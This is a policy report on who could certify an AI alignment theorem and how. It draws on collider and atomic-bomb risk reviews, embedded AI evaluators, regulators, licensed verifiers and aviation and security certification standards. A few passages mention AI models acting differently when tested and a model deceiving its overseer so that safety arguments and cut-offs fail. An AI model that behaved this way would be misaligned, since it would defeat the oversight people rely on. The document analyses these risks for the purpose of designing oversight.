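For an alignment theorem, A means that validity, faithfulness, applicability and sufficiency all hold. The probability of this is the product of four probabilities, each estimated on the supposition that the earlier claims hold. The figures here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured any of them:

0.999 × 0.97 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.70.

So even a theorem that looks good on every claim has roughly a 30% chance of failing on at least one. The table shows how that chance changes if further work halves the doubt about one claim and leaves the others unchanged.

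| Claim | Probability that it holds | Probability that all four hold after halving the doubt about this one |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.999 | 69.8% (no visible change) |
| Faithfulness | 0.97 | 70.8% |
| Applicability | 0.8 | 78.5% |
| Sufficiency | 0.9 | 73.6% |

Even a perfect proof check would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the total, because machine checking has already removed almost all doubt about the proof's validity. If the laboratory had offered only a long handwritten proof, a certifier might have put the probability that it was valid at 0.9, and the total would have been 63%. Once five kernels have accepted the proof, money for a sixth would be better spent on checking whether the assumptions hold for the system.

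A failed argument doesn't always lead to disaster. If the argument has a 30% chance of failing, and the chance of disaster is 10% when it fails and negligible when it holds, the remaining risk is about 3%. Halving the doubt about applicability reduces that to about 2%. Using 10% for every kind of failure is crude, though, and a careful certifier would estimate the risk for each kind separately. The published proof for RSA-OAEP had a gap, but the scheme was secure anyway. If sufficiency fails, however, some of the danger that prompted the halt remains.

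The certifier also can't get the total by multiplying separate figures from four experts, because the failures tend to occur together. A laboratory that was careless with its definitions was probably careless with its assumptions too. The chance that all four claims hold is therefore higher than the product of the figures.

### Whether anyone can estimate such probabilities

Many scientists would object that figures like 0.8 are guesses, and the objection has considerable merit. Precise estimates of the probability of catastrophe have a poor record, especially very small ones. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write a safety report on a particle collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The chance of a mistake in deriving such a number is vastly larger than the number itself.

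*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the usual reply, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed figures that experts derive from qualitative judgements, and they have no alternative when they must decide. Continuing a halt is also a decision, with its own downsides, so an official who refuses to estimate the risk is still acting on some view of it.

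Suppose the certifier can say only that applicability is between 0.5 and 0.95. With the other figures as before, the probability that all four claims hold is between 44% and 83%. That range is too wide for an official to judge whether the risk is acceptable. But throughout the range, halving the doubt about validity helps less than halving the doubt about any other claim. The certifier can therefore use even rough figures to decide what to investigate next, and should publish the range rather than a single number.

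### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists have had to rely on theoretical arguments before taking irreversible steps. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, checked the idea and concluded that it was extremely unlikely. In a 1982 interview quoted by the magazine Nautilus, he recalled finding unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Robert Oppenheimer meanwhile took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. By Compton's later account, they agreed they needed more experiments. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had data on how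 readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a full report the following year. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air's electrons would radiate away. Where they lacked data, they chose figures that exaggerated the danger, and the losses still always exceeded the gains. According to the report's summary, reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs much larger than those then planned could reach the dangerous temperatures, and even then another effect would stop the reaction.

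None of this review was independent. Bethe, Teller and Konopinski all worked on the bomb, Teller helped write the report that answered the question he had raised, and the report stayed secret until 1979. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview in which Bethe says that Compton saw neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's better one.

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million.) The physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could have derived the figure (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003). When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe called it "far, far too large" and suggested that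 Compton had made it up. The physics was right, but Compton, who was partly responsible for the decision, may have relied on a risk estimate that no analysis supported.

Bethe (1946) also made the case publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and the elements common in air and water survive there. Bethe treated this only as supplementary evidence, because physicists know the temperatures inside stars from theory. He also insisted that any improved bomb would need a new analysis before a test. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates in the 1950s, without being told why, and found that fusion was less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed.

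Los Alamos made its next large mistake in a different calculation. In March 1954 the Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were excellent physicists who understood the underlying physics and knew that the stakes were high, but they had left out the contribution of one isotope of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model rather than the theory, which this report calls a failure of applicability.

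### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If the strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might convert the nuclei around it into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

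Brookhaven's director asked four physicists from other institutions to review the risks of its collider, RHIC. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that one of them, Frank Wilczek, had already replied in print to a letter about black holes at RHIC and called the idea not credible. All four had research funding from the US Department of Energy, which also paid for the collider, so they were independent of the laboratory but not of its sponsor.

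*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and colleagues, relied mainly on the theoretical argument that a strangelet would be dangerous only if four unlikely things were all true, including that the collisions could make one at all. It also used evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years. They have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, at energies high enough to be relevant, without destroying it.

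The comparison has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision makes moves fast and may break up before it can do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be slow. If collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the two nuclei's center of mass, the Moon's survival is not evidence that RHIC is safe. A panel at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to be common. But that argument fails if strangelets last long enough to be dangerous on Earth and then decay before a star forms. Jaffe and colleagues thought both assumptions very contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the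 risk.

Kent mainly criticised what the physicists considered safe. The CERN panel showed that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was below one in 50 million and called this a stringent bound. With six billion people on Earth, a risk of one in 50 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The panel also wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried the maximum risk the bound allows, the Earth would probably be destroyed. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, but he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek fresh authorisation based on the revised version.

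Kent said that these were upper bounds and that the true risk might well be zero. The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population. Kent's reply is persuasive if the bound is the only evidence, since a bound excludes only risks above it. He noted that British policy on nuclear waste limited the risk of an accident that would kill about five people to one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to everyone alive would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

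Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He made these criticisms even though CERN had partly funded his work. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that researchers usually ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but that this habit is a poor guide here because a 1% chance of overlooking a global catastrophe is alarming.

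The Brookhaven argument had another flaw that its reviewers missed. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can observe only a planet that has survived, so we would see an intact Earth and Moon even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. The conclusion still held, but RHIC had already been running for five years.

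### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) went through more layers of review. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) found no danger. Only one of the six researchers worked at CERN. Before the collider started in 2008, CERN's management asked a group of five for an update. Four of them belonged to CERN's own theory division. One member of the group, Mangano, had also co-written the study of black holes on which the update relied.

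Their report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, answered the fear that the LHC might make microscopic black holes in three stages:

1. Theory predicts that any such black hole would evaporate at once.
2. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same charged black holes, and the Earth and Sun would have stopped them. Both bodies still exist.
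3. If it were stable and had no charge, one made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, which would soon have destroyed them. Astronomers see many that are very old.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each stage covers some of the cases where the previous one fails, but they still thought the report should not settle the question. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With a population of 6.5 billion, the chance of a flawed argument times the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered an argument for that figure.

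The president of CERN's Council, its governing body, asked for an independent opinion. According to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the panel was five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The panel endorsed the LSAG report, and the full committee of 20 then approved it unanimously (CERN Courier, *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC*, 2008). The members came from outside CERN, but the committee's job is to advise the Council on scientific matters. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* also lists endorsements from three physics societies and many famous physicists, including Wilczek. These reviewers were well qualified to find an error in the physics, but most belonged to the profession that wanted the LHC and may have shared that profession's blind spots.

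Ellis and colleagues offered one check that did not depend on anyone's reputation. Their case against strangelets assumed that heavy-ion collisions behave like a very hot furnace, in which strangelets would melt. They pointed out that the first thousand collisions would test this assumption. CERN reported in 2011 that the early data confirmed the main parts of the argument.

The clearance covered only the machine the physicists had analysed. When others proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the black-hole calculations in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*. Bethe had also asked for new calculations for new bombs, and a certifier should ask for a new analysis whenever a laboratory wants to train a larger system.

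### Where the comparison with AI fails

The collider safety arguments can be checked against nature. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays have repeated the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth alone. Cosmic-ray collisions don't match the LHC's exactly, but this record gives some protection even if the theory is wrong. There is no comparable record for AI systems more capable than people. Experiments on smaller systems are the nearest substitute, but they may not show what a larger one would do. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

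The risk if the argument fails also differs between colliders and AI. A collider could destroy the Earth only if several things that physicists have no reason to believe were true, so the risk is probably tiny even if the safety report is badly flawed. With AI, the halt would mean that governments already thought the danger was serious. *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The 1% in the first example of this section may therefore be much too low for AI.

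A certifier can still copy the LHC review's early check and its use of several arguments. For the early check, the laboratory could name measurements from the first days of training that would show an assumption to be false, and agree to stop if they did. To see how a second argument helps, suppose the theorem has a 30% chance of failing, as in the invented example, and a separate hardware cut-off would prevent disaster in four out of five of those cases. If the chance of disaster when both fail is 10%, the cut-off reduces the remaining risk from 3% to 0.6%.

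That calculation works only if the cut-off and the theorem fail for different reasons. If both depend on an overseer noticing that something is wrong, a system that deceives the overseer defeats both. The cut-off might then help in only one case in five, which would leave a risk of 2.4%.

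## Who could issue the certificate

Brookhaven and CERN both arranged safety reviews of their own colliders. An AI laboratory that applies to resume training would probably offer to arrange its own review too, so officials need to know who else could do it.

A certifier must be competent to judge every claim it signs for and independent of anyone who gains if training restarts. To judge whether the result applies, it also needs access to the system and its training records. It needs enough standing that people who distrust the laboratory, including rival governments, will believe it. Only the governments that ordered the halt can end it, whatever the certifier finds.

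### Developers and the assessors they let in

The laboratory that built the system has the best access to it and employs many of the people who know most about whether the assumptions hold. But it also has the largest stake in the answer, so few outsiders would trust a certificate it wrote for itself. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

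Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

Anthropic can still remove confidential details, which can matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

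For an alignment theorem, redactions would mostly affect applicability. A laboratory can publish a proof and its definitions without revealing how to build the system, so anyone could check validity and faithfulness. Evidence that the assumptions hold would come from training data, code and the network's weights, which developers guard closely. The public would then learn the assessors' conclusion about applicability, the most doubtful claim, but not the reasons for it.

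OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Goodfire will analyse networks' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how good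 OpenAI's own alignment tests are.

Apollo must accept limits on what it publishes. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't report what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

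Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were more concerned about the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

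According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would make a certificate impossible, because a system that a laboratory wants to start training has not been released, and an assessor on these terms could not publish anything about it. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An assessor of a safety theorem should give its full findings to the officials who have to decide instead.

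Some of Transluce's other terms are worth copying. It takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

Assessors also need to start work early in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Similarly, if a theorem is about a training process, somebody has to watch the training to know whether it met the theorem's conditions.

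### Whether paid or friendly assessors are independent

Anthropic is also bringing in and paying for evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. The company says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

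METR is funded by donations, although it acknowledges that developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

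The complaint about authority would matter less during a halt. In 2026 developers let evaluators in voluntarily and could end the arrangement. If a laboratory needed a certificate before it could train, the certifier could refuse to sign until it had seen enough. The complaint about friendships would remain, because it applies to almost everyone who knows the subject well. The certifier could disclose such ties and include people from outside that circle, but it probably couldn't do without METR's kind of expertise.

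### METR's reviews of safety arguments

No outside body has certified an alignment theorem for a frontier system. The closest practice is METR's reviews of developers' arguments that their models are safe. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered two versions of the model Claude, and METR has since done several more.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is laid out somewhat like a proof, with eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the right dangers. A certifier would have to make a similar claim about sufficiency.

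The third claim is supported by four others, which concern experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training processes, the training of these particular models, and tests of their alignment. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", while the conclusion is "very unlikely". Combining them into this stronger conclusion is reasonable only if the four kinds of evidence wouldn't all mislead for the same reason. A model that hides its aims well might make both the tests and the experience with earlier models misleading.

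Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that METR's own methods would have detected a higher risk.

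This is a good example for a certifier to follow. The reviewers judged the conclusion separately from the argument for it, and they explained why they believed the conclusion. Their reason affects whether the verdict applies to later models. If a model is safe because it is weak, a stronger one may not be, so a finding like this would not support a laboratory's plan to train one.

An earlier review shows the same separation more clearly. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence,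 including its own tests. A simple "pass" or "fail" could not have told readers that the conclusion was acceptable but Anthropic's argument for it was inadequate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A certifier could likewise report that an assumption holds for now but is close to failing.

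The October review also had weaknesses that a certifier shouldn't copy. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not use that right or redact anything, but readers can't tell whether it would have allowed a harsher review to be published.

METR's experience is in testing models and judging evidence about them, so it could help most with applicability. Its reviews are not evidence that it could tell whether a Lean definition of "deception" is faithful.

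### Regulators and state institutes

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules for them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model that may pose a systemic risk, and require access to that model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

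A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the office. Its members must be independent of AI developers, and the panel can formally alert the office to a risk. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and these rules would allow it to choose a logician who reads Lean.

But the AI Act gives neither body the task of ruling on theorems. If a developer cited a theorem to argue that a model's risks were acceptable, the office might examine it to judge whether the developer had met its legal duties. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU, so the office's powers may not extend to a system that a laboratory in another country has not yet trained.

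Britain's AISI has technical expertise but no legal power to demand access to models, so it relies on agreements with developers. It is part of a government department, and its researchers have tested unreleased models and published work on alignment and monitoring. It was the official body best able to judge an alignment theorem, but if it had to judge one of Resolution's theorems, it would be judging the work of former colleagues.

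The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it told the centre to work with companies through voluntary agreements and to focus on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. A theorem about shutdown falls outside that remit. But the institute has useful experience, because it runs a programme in which accredited laboratories test cryptographic products against a published standard.

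Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These company audits would not require anyone to decide whether a theorem is true of the developer's next system. Auditors could still help by confirming that the developer's training records are complete, since anyone certifying that a theorem applies would depend on those records.

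None of these bodies has a mandate to certify an alignment theorem. A government could give one of them the task fairly easily, but hiring people who can do it would be harder. A body that relied on outside help would turn to organisations that already advise others. METR, for example, partners with AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. If METR advised both the laboratory's assessors and the regulator, their opinions would not be fully independent.

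### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal is for governments to license private companies or nonprofits to do the judging. Advocates call them independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The handout *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a system in which a public authority sets goals, such as an acceptable level of risk, and IVOs turn them into technical criteria and check AI models against these. A model loses its certification if it no longer meets the criteria, and an IVO loses its licence if it is no longer independent of industry.

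According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, lawmakers have taken up several IVO schemes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. A California bill that would have protected certified companies from some lawsuits failed in 2026. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets a state department approve up to five IVOs.

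The argument for this approach is that private specialists understand the technology better than civil servants and can update their criteria faster than a legislature. Faster updates are an advantage for a new kind of theorem, because nobody could write detailed criteria for it in advance. An IVO could also hire both Lean programmers and alignment researchers, at salaries a government department might not match.

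An AI Frontiers article objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisation that certifies them, so a strict IVO would lose customers to a lenient one. The article proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money.

Letting a laboratory choose its IVO causes trouble even if every IVO is honest. Suppose a result is unsound, and each of five IVOs has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake. If the laboratory can apply to each in turn until one approves it, and their mistakes are independent, its chance of getting approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The remedy is for the authority to assign the IVO, pay it from a levy on all developers, and publish every refusal.

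Insurance works less well for the dangers that would motivate a halt. An insurer with $10 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $10 billion or $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. If an accident killed everyone, the insurer would pay nothing because no one would be left to make a claim. Insurers might still be good judges of smaller failures, and their prices would reveal something about how likely they thought those failures were.

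### International bodies

A certificate from one country's institute might not convince another country that had also stopped training. Two international groups have more standing. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on more than 100 experts and has the backing of about 30 countries.

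The UN panel and the safety report both summarise existing research. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and the safety report makes no policy recommendations. Neither group has access to unreleased systems or a procedure for judging a single result, and there would be little literature on a new theorem for them to summarise. They might be more useful as a neutral source of names if governments needed reviewers whom no laboratory had chosen.

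Some campaigners have drafted treaties that include a body of this kind. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an international AI safety commission that would set limits on the computing power used in training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement gives similar work to a technical body under a coalition led by the United States and China. Both drafts focus on limiting and inspecting computing power, and leave these bodies to work out what evidence would justify loosening the limits.

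Certifying validity does not require a treaty body. Researchers in Beijing and Washington can each run the same proof through kernels on their own computers, without having to trust each other. Evidence of applicability is much harder to share because it includes the secrets that rivals most want. An inspector who saw enough to certify a system might also learn how to build it. Governments might accept a small team of inspectors from several countries who examine the system at the laboratory and publish only their findings.

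### Where regulators already accept proofs

Aviation and computer security both have rules for accepting a formal proof as evidence, and those rules cover far more than the proof.

Civil aviation authorities accept DO-178C, an industry standard, as a way to show that an aircraft's software is safe enough. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers use mathematical proof instead of some reviews and tests. Airbus had already used proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program one at a time, for some of the A380's software.

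DO-333 requires the language of the proof to have a precise mathematical meaning. The manufacturer also has to justify the method as sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. If a program does the checking and nobody checks its output another way, the manufacturer has to give evidence that the program is reliable. For Lean, that evidence could include the consistency proof of the con-leche kernel.

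The manufacturer must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, including those about the computer and the range of its inputs, much as in an assumption register. However much it has proved, it must still test the software on the real hardware. For the off-switch theorem, a similar rule would require written evidence that the robot's goal is the human's good, and trials with a real switch.

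Common Criteria, an international standard for judging the security of computer products, has seven levels of assurance. At the highest, EAL7, the developer must provide a mathematical model of the product's security policy, a proof that the model is secure, and a demonstration that the design corresponds to the model. Evaluators then run their own tests and attack the product as a skilled and well-equipped opponent would.

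Its rules on assumptions are looser than DO-333's about a product's surroundings and stricter about the product itself. Developers may assume things about the surroundings, for example that only trained staff can enter the room. Evaluators treat these assumptions as true without testing them, so the customer has to make sure that they hold. But developers have to show how the product itself behaves and may not assume anything about it.

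That rule would greatly change what a laboratory must show to apply the off-switch theorem. The laboratory could assume that the overseer answers within a minute, since this concerns the product's surroundings, and leave the operator to arrange it. But it would have to demonstrate that the robot pursues the human's good, since this concerns the product itself, and nobody knows how to demonstrate that for a trained network. A certifier could adopt the rule immediately by marking which assumptions in the assumption register describe the AI system itself.

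Few products reach EAL7, and those that do tend to be simple. One is the Dutch firm Fox-IT's data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction. Both standards suit things that engineers design part by part to a specification, so they would fit a hardware cut-off far better than a trained network.

Common Criteria also shows how a licensed verifier can work with a public authority. A licensed laboratory does the evaluation, usually at the developer's expense, but a national body supervises the work and decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate carries a disclaimer that it is neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and a certifier that added the same disclaimer to a safety theorem would be declining responsibility for it.

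### Several signatories

No candidate passes all four tests. The laboratory has the access, METR has some of it along with experience of safety arguments, the AI Office has legal powers, and the UN panel has standing. The obvious solution is to divide the certificate, with a different body signing for each claim:

| Claim | Possible signatory | What it would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A public standards institute that runs the kernels itself | A computer large enough for the longest proofs |
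| Faithfulness | A panel of named readers that the laboratory did not choose | More people who know both Lean and alignment |
| Applicability | A state institute such as AISI, with evaluators inside the laboratory | A legal right to see the system and to publish its findings |
| Sufficiency | Risk analysts whom the governments behind the halt appoint | A written statement of what the halt was for |

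Each body would then sign only what it understands. Nobody could obtain the whole certificate by pressuring one body, and officials could see which claim lacked a signature. Errors would also be easier to fix. If somebody found a soundness bug in Lean, the standards institute could suspend its part and recheck the proof while the other bodies left theirs in place.

The objection is that nobody would be responsible for the whole argument. Suppose each body signs when it is 90% sure of its own claim, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four claims hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Each body would have met its own standard and would have no reason to point out that officials were restarting training with a one-in-three chance that something in the argument is wrong. To be 90% sure of the whole, officials would need each body to be about 97% sure of its part.

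Dividing the work can also leave the connection between the parts unchecked. Suppose the readers approve a definition in which a "shutdown order" is a message from a registered operator. The engineers then test the system with messages from the control room, and it obeys every time. Both groups sign, and both are right about what they examined, but nobody has checked that the control room's messages count as coming from a registered operator in the finished system. The proof of OCB2 had a similar flaw at the point where two correct parts were joined.

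Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS had pushed the nose down. An international team of aviation authorities then reviewed how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane. Specialists had looked at pieces of MCAS, but the team found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate it as a complete and integrated function.

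The FAA had signed for the whole aircraft, so a final signature is not enough unless the body giving it also does work of its own. For an alignment theorem, a lead certifier would confirm that all four statements concern the same theorem and the same version of the system. It would match each term in the formal statement to the part of the system it describes, decide how confident each signatory must be, and estimate the chance that the whole argument fails.

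The lead certifier would have to be a public body, since it would need the power to reject a signatory's work and send it back. A regulator such as the AI Office could probably learn to do this sooner than learn to judge the theorem. If no public body will sign for the whole, the developer is the only remaining party that claims responsibility for it. Anthropic made this claim when it hired Accenture, saying, "The safety of our models remains our responsibility."

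## How a dispute over assumptions could be decided

Suppose the laboratory says its system meets every assumption of the theorem, and an outside researcher says it fails one. Somebody then has to decide whether that assumption is well enough supported to rely on. No such dispute has yet arisen over an alignment theorem. The nearest precedent is a dispute about a computer chip, which reached the English High Court in 1991 and ended before a judge ruled.

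### The VIPER chip

In the 1980s a team of three at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a fault could kill people, such as aircraft controls. The team kept the chip simple so that they could prove its design correct, and described it at four levels of detail. The top level specifies what each instruction should do. The second breaks each instruction into steps, and the third describes the chip's main components. The fourth describes its logic gates, the small circuits that handle single bits. A complete proof would show that the gates do what the top level specifies. The fullest account of VIPER is in *Knowing Machines*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie.

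The laboratory's director called VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to a newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). The proof covered much less. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge working under contract to the laboratory, had used a proof assistant to connect the top two levels in more than a million inference steps. But as Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, the proof never evaluated the expression that both levels used for the chip's arithmetic unit, so it gave no evidence that VIPER could add.

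Cohn then tried to connect the top level to the components. She worked out what the components would do for each instruction, but stopped before comparing this with what the top level required. She also had to assume that nobody reset the chip and that its memory always responded in time. The formal statement included these conditions, but Cohn warned that people writing advertisements could easily leave them out.

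Reviewing the project for NASA, Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, concluded that VIPER had not been formally verified. Their findings fit in a short table:

| Link in the argument | What supported it |
|---|---|
| Top level to steps | A complete machine-checked proof |
| Top level to components | An unfinished machine-checked proof |
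| Components to logic gates | Simulation and informal checking |
| Logic gates to the physical chip | Nothing that a proof could cover |

John Kershaw, one of the designers, wrote the foreword to this critical report. He accepted that more remained to be done and agreed with Fetzer, the philosopher discussed earlier, that nobody can strictly prove anything about a physical device.

By then companies had invested money in the claim. Charter Technologies, a small English firm, held a licence to sell software for VIPER, and few customers wanted it. VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian railway supplier, threatened in 1990 to sue both Charter and the Ministry of Defence for misrepresentation, according to a news report that Randell (1990) circulated. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging that nobody had proved the design. The ministry denied the allegations and required Charter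 to put up £75,000 towards the ministry's legal costs in case Charter lost. Charter stopped trading in May and dropped the case. It had also lost other contracts with the ministry, so the £75,000 may not have been the reason it closed.

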